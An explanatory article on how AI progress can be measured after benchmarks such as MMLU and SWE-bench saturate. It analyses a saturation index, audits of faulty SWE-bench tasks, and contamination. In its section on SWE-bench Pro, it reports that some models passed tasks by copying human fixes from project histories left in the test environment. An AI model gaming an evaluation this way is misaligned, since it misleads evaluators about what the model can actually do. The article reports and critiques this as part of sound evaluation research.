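# How to measure AI capability progress once SWE-bench and MMLU are saturated

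## When is a benchmark saturated?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of tasks a model does correctly, and developers publish it when they release a new model. For several years, these comparisons relied heavily on two benchmarks, MMLU (an exam) and SWE-bench (a collection of software repairs). The best models now score so high on both, and so close to one another, that researchers can no longer tell from the scores which model is better or how fast the field is moving. They call a benchmark in this state saturated. Many other benchmarks are also saturated. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, tests that their designers expected to stay hard for years now become saturated within months.

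MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, at levels from undergraduate to professional. The results tracker LLM Reference puts the total at 15,908 questions in its entry *MMLU*. Each question has four answer choices, so random guessing scores about 25%. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and CodeSOTA, another tracker, lists GPT-5.2 at 92.4% in 2026. LLM Reference lists a top score of 98.0% but doesn't record who ran the test or how.

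SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix problems in existing software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that each task comes from a resolved problem report from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the project's code from before the fix, and has to change the code so that the problem goes away. Hidden tests, which are automatic checks that the model never sees, then determine whether the change counts as a fix. Most of the scores that developers quote are for SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that human engineers judged solvable. The programmer Simon Willison found that 231 of the 500 come from one project, the web framework Django.

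To repair software, a model has to read files, run programs and try again when something fails. A model that works over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser is called an agent, and the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. A SWE-bench score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, from the tracker Wizwand, lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 76%, 68.4% and 74.6% with three different scaffolds. Evaluators also have to keep the agent away from the answers. In *SWE-bench Verified*, the research group Epoch AI runs the tasks in an isolated container without network access and deletes each project's history from after the problem report, because it contains the human solution.

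Comparison is hardest among frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date. To give scores a meaning beyond the ranking, benchmark designers often collect a human baseline, which is the success rate or working time of people on the same tasks. Some also keep their tasks in a private test set to guard against contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. The company Surge AI does this with RiemannBench, a set of 25 research-level mathematics problems.

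A benchmark's ceiling is the highest score a model can legitimately reach, and it is below 100% when some tasks are faulty. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, found defects in 28 of the 89 command-line tasks for agents in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised agents' scores by up to 12 percentage points. Nobody knows how far below 100% a benchmark's ceiling is until someone has audited the tasks.

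### Human level, a pass mark, or lost separation

Writers on AI use the word "saturated" for at least three conditions. One is that models match human performance. On MMLU, the usual reference is an estimated 89.8% for human experts, and CodeSOTA's figure for GPT-5.2 is higher. This comparison is easy to understand but a poor guide to whether a benchmark is still useful. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) objects that many benchmarks have no human baseline, or only an inconsistently measured one, and that a benchmark can still separate models after all of them have passed the human mark. Chess ratings, for example, still clearly rank programs that no human can beat.

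In *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, Deveci and Ataman (2025) counted a benchmark as saturated once any model had reached 80%. They applied this rule to 52 benchmarks, using scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models up to August 2025, and found that 27 were saturated. Most of the other 25 were new, with 15 dating from 2025 and 8 from 2024. The two older ones tested video understanding. Deveci and Ataman also noticed that companies tend to stop reporting a benchmark once their models do well on it. Anthropic followed this pattern in July 2026 in its system card for Claude Opus 5, the document that describes the model and its test results. The summary table omits both MMLU and SWE-bench Verified, although the text later gives a score of 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

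The 80% mark is convenient and arbitrary. Its meaning depends on the score expected from guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and near zero on SWE-bench. A benchmark can also pass the mark while still separating recent models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench, R&D World (2026) lists 80.3% for Claude Mythos 5, 80.0% for Claude Fable 5, 69.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6% for GPT-5.5, a range of more than 20 points.

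Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the scores of the top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the ceiling. When the top models bunch together well below the ceiling, they call it stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation. It is a set of grid puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few samples. That stagnation has since ended, and models now bunch at high scores. In Anthropic's table from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol both score 97.5%.

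This definition is the most useful of the three for tracking progress, but models can also score the same because they are equally capable. Stanford HAI found four companies within 25 Elo points of each other in March 2026 on the Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two models. With a 25-point gap, the higher-rated model wins about 54% of the votes. If the leading models are that close, a benchmark on which they tie may be working properly.

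Practitioners often judge saturation less formally. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, saturated at 94%. The Terminal-Bench team judges each task separately. It calls a task saturated when every model in the latest generation, across all the model families it tests, solves the task five times out of five, and it removed such tasks from version 4.0. As a result, scores on the new version are not comparable with scores on the old one, and the team tells users to run their models again.

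### The saturation index, step by step

To turn their definition into a number, Akhtar and colleagues built an index that anyone can compute from a leaderboard. Suppose a model solves a share *s* of *n* tasks. With a different draw of *n* similar tasks the score would have come out a little higher or lower, and the standard error estimates the typical size of that wobble:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

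Adding tasks reduces the error slowly, since halving it takes four times as many tasks. In this formula, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of tasks, n, with an effective test size of n^0.5, so 500 tasks count as about 22. They say the index would otherwise depend too strongly on the size of the test.

The next quantity is the gap between the best model, with score s₁, and the fifth best, with score s₅. Both scores wobble, so the error of the gap combines the two:

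SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

Dividing the gap by its error gives R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap), the gap measured in units of its own noise. The index is then

S = exp(−R²)

When the gap is much smaller than the noise, R is near 0 and S is near 1. S falls to 0.37 at R = 1 and to 0.02 at R = 2. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is at least 0.7, very high when it is at least 0.9, and low or very low when it is below 0.3.

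The table shows the formula applied to a hypothetical benchmark of 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth best 93%. One calculation uses the effective size and the other uses all 500 tasks.

| | Effective size (about 22) | Full size (500) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the 95% score | 4.6 points | 1.0 point |
| Standard error of the 93% score | 5.4 points | 1.1 points |
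| Error of the gap | 7.1 points | 1.5 points |
| R | 0.28 | 1.33 |
| S | 0.92 | 0.17 |

The same two scores on the same test can be rated as very high or low saturation, depending on an exponent that Akhtar and colleagues chose by convention. Some reduction in *n* is reasonable because the tasks are not all independent. Of the 500 tasks, 231 come from Django, so a model that knows Django well gains on many at once. But a cut from 500 to 22 is drastic. The formula further inflates the noise estimate by treating the two models' errors as unrelated, although both models face the same tasks and tend to fail on the same hard ones.

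The labels are also somewhat questionable. The index rates saturation as low in the full-size column, but R there is 1.33, well below the 1.96 that a conventional 95% significance test requires, so the two models are statistically indistinguishable even at full size.

Five benchmarks from the study show how much the index depends on the exponent. MATH-500 contains competition mathematics problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite popular misconceptions. LiveBench's makers regularly replace its questions, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 expert-written questions. The gaps and the first set of index values come from Akhtar and colleagues. The values in the last column were calculated using their formula with the full number of questions.

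| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth | S, effective size | S, full size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 point | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 points | 0.77 | below 0.01 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 points | 0.55 | below 0.01 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 points | 0.22 | below 0.01 |

The order of the five benchmarks hardly changes, but most of their saturation levels do. LiveCodeBench, for example, drops from high to very low.

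The index is also only as reliable as the leaderboard, because it depends on which model ranks fifth. Five Claude models have published scores on SWE-bench Verified from the middle of 2026: Opus 5 at 96.0% in Anthropic's system card, and Mythos 5 at 95.5%, Fable 5 at 95.0%, Mythos Preview at 93.9% and Opus 4.8 at 88.6% in R&D World's table. With the effective size, the index for these five is 0.42, a moderate value. Dropping Opus 4.8 and measuring the gap from first to fourth raises it to 0.90. Adding one more competitor at about 94% would have the same effect, but OpenAI, the obvious candidate, no longer reports its scores on this benchmark.

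### What the 60-benchmark study found

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that large AI developers issued between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that used only text, had clear documentation and a usable leaderboard, and appeared in at least five of the reports. They then searched the research literature to fill gaps, such as in multilingual tests, which brought the total to 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's properties, such as its age, how many questions it had, who wrote them and whether they were public.

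The index was at least 0.7 on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and at least 0.9 on 14 of those. Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, with 54.5% of those more than five years old reaching 0.7, compared with 42.9% of those from the previous two years. Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression with all the properties at once and found that age and test size had the most consistent association with the index, which was higher for older benchmarks and lower for larger ones.

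Several features that designers rely on made no measurable difference to saturation. Benchmarks with private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, and the 31 benchmarks with open-ended answers were no less saturated than the 28 with fixed options. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also younger (32.9 months on average, against 48.9), and Akhtar and colleagues attribute the difference to age. After adjusting for age, they also found no link between saturation and how often other researchers cited a benchmark. Only the choice of who writes the questions seemed to help, as expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age.

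The finding on test size follows partly from the index's formula, which includes the number of questions. For any given gap, a larger test gets a lower value, whatever its quality. A larger test can resolve smaller differences, but showing that did not require a regression. The regression fits very well, accounting for about 88% of the variation, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the number of questions is already part of the index. Sixty cases are also few for so many properties.

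The average index rises only weakly with benchmark age, from 0.51 to 0.52 to 0.60 across the three age groups, and Akhtar and colleagues say the trend is not statistically significant. Their explanation is that scores converge because developers optimise against a fixed target for years. This is plausible, but the data do not test it, because the study measured each benchmark at only one point in time.

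The evidence on private test sets is even weaker. The paper gives the number of private benchmarks as eight in one passage and four in another, and either number is too small to detect anything but an enormous effect. Keeping a test private is also meant to keep its answers out of the training data, so that scores reflect capability rather than memorization. A private test can do this even when the best models' scores converge, so designers would be wrong to treat the study as a reason to make every test public.

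The most serious weakness of the index is that it does not measure how close scores are to the benchmark's ceiling. By definition, a saturated benchmark has top scores near its ceiling, but ceilings are rarely known, so Akhtar and colleagues use the best model's score instead. The index therefore measures only how close the top scores are to each other. LiveBench has the highest value in the table above, 0.99, with top scores of about 79%. The formula even gives slightly higher values to scores near the middle of the scale, because they are noisier. Two models at 51% and 49% on a 500-task test produce an index of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for models at 95% and 93%. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that a case like LiveBench is stagnation, yet they include such cases in the 29. That figure is best read as the number of benchmarks on which the leading models score close together, given a generous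 allowance for noise. The study does not establish how many of those benchmarks have nothing left to measure.

Some of its examples are also out of date. Akhtar and colleagues named ARC-AGI among the expert-designed benchmarks that had stayed unsaturated despite long exposure. A few months later, models scored 97.5% on its first version.

### When saturation is good news

A benchmark can saturate because models have learned to do what it tests. Akhtar and colleagues argue that if the tasks are sound and cover the ability in question, scores that converge near the ceiling are a sign of mastery, and the benchmark has served its purpose. A developer who needs a model for that job no longer has to choose between these models on accuracy.

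In the Epoch AI podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads the research group's benchmarking team, argues that a benchmark is worth having even if models reach 100% on the day of its release, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. He also doubts that benchmarks have to saturate quickly. GPQA, the source of GPQA Diamond's science questions, appeared at the end of 2023, before the current kind of reasoning models, and he estimates that it lasted about two years. It was expensive to make. Experts wrote the questions, and specialists in other fields tried them, to show that a physicist, for example, could not work out the chemistry answers. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski is a little less optimistic. He expects people to keep using benchmarks because they want a quick way to compare new models, but thinks they may now learn less of what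 they want to know from each one.

Burnham's argument holds only if the score measures what readers think it measures. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a benchmark with known flaws as the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about what models can do has been answered. They worry especially about regulators, who may write a list of benchmarks into their rules and then be unable to revise it as fast as the benchmarks become outdated. OpenAI came to see SWE-bench Verified as such a benchmark. When it stopped reporting the score, it said that further gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training.

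## Why did SWE-bench and its first replacement stop working?

In February 2026, OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Less than five months later, it withdrew that recommendation. Its engineers had found that many tasks in both benchmarks have tests that reject correct solutions. Models had also seen some of the answers during training, or could look them up during the evaluation. Most of the faulty tasks arose because SWE-bench's makers took the hidden tests from work that developers had done for another purpose.

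### From a bug report to a task

Open-source projects usually keep their code on the website GitHub, where users report a problem by opening an issue. A developer who fixes the problem submits a pull request, which contains the changed code and often new tests for it. SWE-bench is built from these pairs of issues and pull requests. The original set has 2,294 tasks, according to SWE-bench's website. The projects' own tests serve as the hidden tests.

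OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that every SWE-bench task has two sets of tests. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass once the human fix is in place, so they show whether the model has fixed the problem. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they show whether the model has broken anything else. A solution counts only if it passes every test in both sets.

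This kind of grading is cheap and needs no human judge. But the developer wrote the new tests to check one particular fix, often after a discussion that the model never sees. In a task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, the issue is that a function ignores one of its options. The developers decided to retire the option instead of fixing it. The hidden test requires their exact warning message, so a model that makes the option work will fail.

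OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified to get rid of such tasks. It had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 tasks from the original set. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how vague the issue was, and again on how likely the tests were to reject a valid solution. A single rating of 2 or 3 removed the task. The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks as too vague and 61.1% as unfairly tested, and removed 68.3% in all. From the remaining 540 or so, OpenAI kept as many of the long tasks as it could and drew the rest at random to reach 500. Only 45 of the 500 would take a developer more than an hour.

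GPT-4o, OpenAI's model at the time, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. Easier tasks may explain part of the increase. But scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if the developers had mostly removed impossible tasks.

### The audit of February 2026

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before OpenAI stopped using the benchmark. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported.

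They found material faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of the human fix that the issue doesn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions that the issue doesn't ask for. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

A task from pylint, a program that checks Python code, shows how a narrow test can reject a correct fix. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. The task is to make these diagrams include type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the new test file imports, but the issue doesn't mention that name. If a model's fix draws the right diagrams but uses a different function name, the test file stops with an import error before checking any diagrams, and the model fails the task.

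The audit's example of a wide test comes from the algebra library SymPy. A developer had fixed three issues with one function in a single pull request. The task describes only one of them, but the hidden tests cover all three. OpenAI often saw models make the requested fix and then fail the tests for the other two issues.

OpenAI chose tasks that o3 often failed, so its engineers were more likely to find tests that reject good work than tests that accept bad work. But METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would turn down many of the solutions that pass.

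### What the models remembered

The issues, fixes and tests in SWE-bench are public. OpenAI warned in 2024 that the internet text used to train models probably included them. It later found signs of this in its own GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of these tasks, from Django, has tests that require a parameter called `edit_only`, although the issue doesn't explicitly ask for it. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2.

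OpenAI then automated a wider search for contamination. For every task in SWE-bench Verified, it gave GPT-5 the task's ID, the description, the human fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get another model to reveal the same information. It could reword its questions, change the other model's instructions or write the first words of its answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new detail about the task the other model had revealed. Since GPT-5 might have given the answers away, a second judge checked the strongest cases for leaks. People then reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

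The three models under interrogation were GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. All of them recalled something, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini gave the most striking answer. From a task's ID alone, it reproduced details of the description and the human fix, including the new rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change.
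- GPT-5.2 received a fragment of a description about missing usernames. It named the right file and method and gave the exact condition in the fix, which also covers missing passwords. The fragment did not mention passwords.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from the astronomy library Astropy word for word. This is weaker evidence than it looks. The human fix deleted those lines, so they were already in Astropy's public code, and a model taking the test can read them there anyway.

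The questioning shows that all three models had seen SWE-bench material or the code behind it. But OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recall, or how much that knowledge raised their scores.

Another way to detect contamination is to compare scores on familiar and unfamiliar problems. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026), accepted by *Communications of the ACM*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that did this for two older programming benchmarks. Models scored 32% to 62.5% better on the problems that most resembled their training data than on those that resembled it least. This method estimates how much contamination raises scores, but the estimate is probably too high, because problems that appear often in training data may also be easier.

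Developers now check their own results for signs of memorization, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published scores despite seeing such signs. Ganhotra found a footnote to Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.7 stating that these checks flag some of the problems in both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.5 has a similar note beside the Pro score.

### A harder test with the same flaw

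Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, set out to fix several of these problems in *SWE-Bench Pro*. In SWE-bench Verified, 161 of the 500 human fixes changed only one or two lines. SWE-bench Pro excludes such small edits, and its average fix changes 107.4 lines across 4.1 files. Its 1,865 tasks come from 41 projects, with at most 100 from each, so no project dominates as Django does in Verified.

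To limit contamination, Deng and colleagues divided the tasks into three sets. The 731 public tasks and 858 unpublished ones come from projects with copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes software based on the code to release it on the same terms. They expected this legal risk to keep companies from training on the code. The other 276 tasks use private code bought from startups.

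SWE-bench Pro also addresses the pylint problem. People rewrote each task's description, added requirements based on the hidden tests and, where necessary, gave the function names that the tests expect. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% without them, so a score on SWE-bench Pro depends heavily on how well people wrote the requirements.

OpenAI reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that rise comes from a change in test conditions. The lower figure matches a run of GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort, with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. At high effort, GPT-5 scored 25.9% under those limits but 41.8% in the main results, for which the paper mentions no cost limit. The best model in the main results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. From that score, the gain is about 37 points instead of 57, which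 is still very fast.

Some models also found answers inside the test environment, in project histories that still contained the human fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after it caught some models copying solutions from these histories. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, describes changes made to the official environment to prevent this. If evaluators left the histories in place, their scores may reflect copied answers, even for models that had never seen the tasks.

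### The second audit

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates the post to July 8, 2026, the week OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol.

This audit began with an automated filter, which checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as suspect. In one review of the suspect tasks, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the public set). In a separate review, five software engineers examined each suspect task and found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's final estimate was about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks among those would add to these totals.

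The first audit had also found two of these fault types. Some tests required unstated details of the human fix, and some descriptions left out requirements that the tests enforced. Other descriptions pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. The audit also found tests that covered too little of the requested change, so incomplete solutions could pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4% of the public tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

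OpenAI could have learned much of this in February. The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, the LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* presented a Claude-assisted audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so they don't check this requirement. Another task's tests require a wrong answer because the project's developers had mistakenly made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark kept the tests from before they noticed. A commenter who audited the whole set later estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable.

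OpenAI's explanation is that developers write the tests in a pull request to check one specific change, not to judge every possible solution. SWE-bench Pro, like SWE-bench, took its tests from project histories. The added requirements fixed some of the mismatches, but they depended on people noticing every detail that a test assumed.

### Scores above the ceiling

The audits let us estimate each benchmark's ceiling. If none of the 82 faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified can be solved legitimately and the other 418 all can, the ceiling is 83.6%. Yet Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives a score of 96.0%, averaged over five trials, which is about 20 failures per trial. Even if every failure was on a faulty task, Opus 5 must have passed an average of at least 62 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had found extremely difficult or impossible.

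An earlier review of SWE-bench Verified gives a higher ceiling. For Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems could solve. Although they were deliberately strict, they judged 14 of the 40 invalid. From this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was faulty. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its website.

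For SWE-bench Pro, the calculation has to leave out tasks whose main fault is lenient tests, since a good model can still pass them. That leaves about 25% of tasks faulty by the engineers' count and 23% by the agents' count.

| Benchmark | Audit | Tasks that may reject correct work | Implied ceiling | High score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | Brand and Denain | 5–10% | 90–95% | 96.0% |
| Verified | OpenAI | 16.4% | 83.6% | 96.0% |
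| Pro, public set | OpenAI, agents' review | about 23% | about 77% | 80.3% |
| Pro, public set | OpenAI, engineers | about 25% | about 75% | 80.3% |
| Pro, public set | Commenter on LessWrong | 15–24% | 76–85% | 80.3% |

Scores above these ceilings suggest that models are passing some tasks from memory. A model trained on pylint's code after the fix can supply the function name `get_annotation`, and OpenAI found that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training. If memory accounts for most of the excess, the last dozen points on SWE-bench Verified measure exposure to the benchmark.

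But a model can also pass a faulty task honestly. OpenAI concedes that some models might think to create a function called `get_annotation`, a natural name for a function that fetches annotations. A model that checks the rest of SymPy's function while fixing one bug might find the other two. And o3 did not consistently solve the 138 audited tasks, so it may have solved some of them occasionally. The audit may also have been too strict. For its own study, METR considered it fairly reasonable to assume that the tests in SWE-bench Verified never reject a solution that a maintainer would accept.

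Scores from after the February audit are also evidence against a firm limit of 84%. OpenAI had taken the slow progress around 80% as a reason to suspect the benchmark. Then Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached 93.9%, compared with 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. According to *SWE-bench*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, Mythos Preview also scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 53.4% for Opus 4.6, and 87.3% on a version with nine programming languages, compared with 77.8%. Memorizing more of Verified would not by itself produce those gains, but the other two tests also use public code, so memorization could have helped on all three.

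Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, wrote on the forum Hacker News that Verified was saturated at 93.9%, but that models below that score still had room to improve. Another commenter there reasonably argued that a model that scores 90% is surely better than one that scores 40%, but that nobody can tell whether the difference between 90% and 93% comes from reasoning or recall.

### Did OpenAI change the test because it was losing?

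OpenAI had a commercial reason to discredit both benchmarks. When it dropped SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at 80.9%, according to CodeSOTA. The timing looked worse in July, when OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Pro in the same week that it released GPT-5.6 Sol. In Anthropic's table, that model scores 64.6% on the benchmark, far behind Claude Fable 5 at 80%. A Chinese news article, Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), accused OpenAI of a double standard for turning against the test just after xAI's Grok 4.5 had overtaken OpenAI.

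OpenAI's interest is real and may explain when it chose to look, but it doesn't explain the faults, which others had found first. The LessWrong audit preceded OpenAI's by more than four months. In May, Datacurve ran ten model configurations three times each on 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and had an AI judge decide whether each solution worked. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the benchmark's tests had rejected 24% of the correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones. Thirty tasks are a small sample, and the judge may have made mistakes. Datacurve also has a product to promote, since Epoch AI lists it as the maker of DeepSWE, a rival coding test. Still, auditors with different interests and methods all found that SWE-bench Pro often rejects correct solutions.

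It is harder to say whether the faults put OpenAI's models at a particular disadvantage. The ranking wouldn't change if the faults lowered every model's score by about the same number of points, but it could if they reward models that remember the human fixes. On DeepSWE, which uses tasks written from scratch, Anthropic reports 72.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 69.7% for Fable 5, the reverse of their order on SWE-bench Pro. The two benchmarks differ in other ways, so this doesn't prove that memory produced Fable 5's 15-point lead on SWE-bench Pro, but it is a good reason not to treat that lead as a measure of coding ability.

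OpenAI could help settle the matter by naming the faulty tasks. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI published the findings of both audits without labels for individual tasks, and argues that no leaderboard should appear without such labels. With them, anyone could recalculate the scores using only the sound tasks. Researchers could also check whether the solutions that pass the faulty tasks contain names and details that a model could only have known from the human fix.

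## Can harder exam questions replace MMLU?

An exam is simpler to build than a set of software repair tasks because each question needs only an answer key. When MMLU stopped separating the best models, researchers wrote harder exams, first MMLU-Pro, then GPQA Diamond, and then Humanity's Last Exam. Models now score around 90% or more on the first two and well over 50% on the third. The ARC-AGI series instead uses puzzles that ordinary people can solve but models at first could not. Models later scored well on those puzzles too.

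### Errors in MMLU

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU in 2020. Students had collected its questions from free online sources, including practice papers for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. Scores rose fast and then flattened. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025.

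Lee puts the practical limit on MMLU scores at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Gema and colleagues estimated that error rate in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) by having experts recheck 100 questions from each of the 57 subjects for unclear wording, wrong answer keys, and multiple or no correct options. The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects, with 57% of the sampled virology questions containing one.

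A model can score above the 93% limit, because it can still pick the expected option on a badly worded question or reproduce a wrong answer key it has memorized. But a test-taker who hasn't memorized the answers would struggle to reach the 98.0% that LLM Reference lists. Gema and colleagues also released their rechecked questions as a separate test, MMLU-Redux. *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops AI Index as MMLU Loses Relevance* (Voss, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 96.6% on that test, which suggests that much of what models still seemed to get wrong on MMLU was due to errors in the exam.

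### MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond

For MMLU-Pro (2024), Wang and colleagues removed every MMLU question that more than four of eight models answered correctly. They added harder questions from other sources, for a total of about 12,000, and raised the number of options from four to ten, which cut the expected score from guessing to 10%. GPT-4o led at release with 72.6%. Voss reports top scores for November 2026 of 89.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max and 89.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was then almost a year old.

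Rein and colleagues built GPQA (2023) by selecting questions based on how people, rather than models, answered them. People who had doctorates in biology, physics or chemistry, or were studying for them, wrote the questions. Specialists in the same field answered them, as did outsiders from other fields, who had unrestricted use of the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. GPQA Diamond is the subset of 198 questions that the specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. On the full set, specialists scored 65%, outsiders 34% and GPT-4 about 39%. Voss gives the 65% as the human score on GPQA Diamond, but it is a poor baseline there because the selection removed questions that specialists had answered wrongly.

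Six models in the score table of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, score between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA Diamond. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about seven questions, only 1.5 times its standard error, so the test can't reliably separate even the first model from the last. Its ranking also differs from that of an index of many tests in the same table. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 95.3% to 93.7% on GPQA Diamond but trails it by seven points on the index. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond as legacy evaluations.

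### An exam of questions that models failed

In early 2025, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) presented a test that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, had organised with Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 specialists from more than 500 institutions contributed questions and competed for a $500,000 prize pool, according to Epoch AI. The questions cover over 100 subjects, and most require a short exact answer, which makes guessing nearly useless. One published question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

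The selection had three steps:

1. The organisers ran every proposed question past the leading models of the day, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if all the models failed it. A multiple-choice question could survive one correct answer, in case that was a lucky guess.
2. Experts reviewed the questions that remained. Scale AI counts more than 70,000 trial questions, of which 13,000 reached the reviewers and 3,000 made the exam.
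3. The organisers then invited the public to report errors and looked for questions that models could simply look up. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that a question came under suspicion if a model answered it correctly with web search and incorrectly without. People checked these questions by hand and removed those with easily found answers. The final version has 2,500 questions.

The first step guaranteed low initial scores, regardless of the models' general ability. Lee reports that the best score at release was 13.4%, from OpenAI's o3-mini.

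Later scores are easy to misread because some models use tools, such as web search and code execution, and others don't. Zoom AI's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* notes that people also often mix results on all 2,500 questions with results on the text-only ones. In the table below, the Mythos Preview scores come from *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's results. The other scores with tools come from OpenAI, and the other two without tools come from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which covers the 2,158 text-only questions.

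| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 65.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% (text only) | 63.8% |
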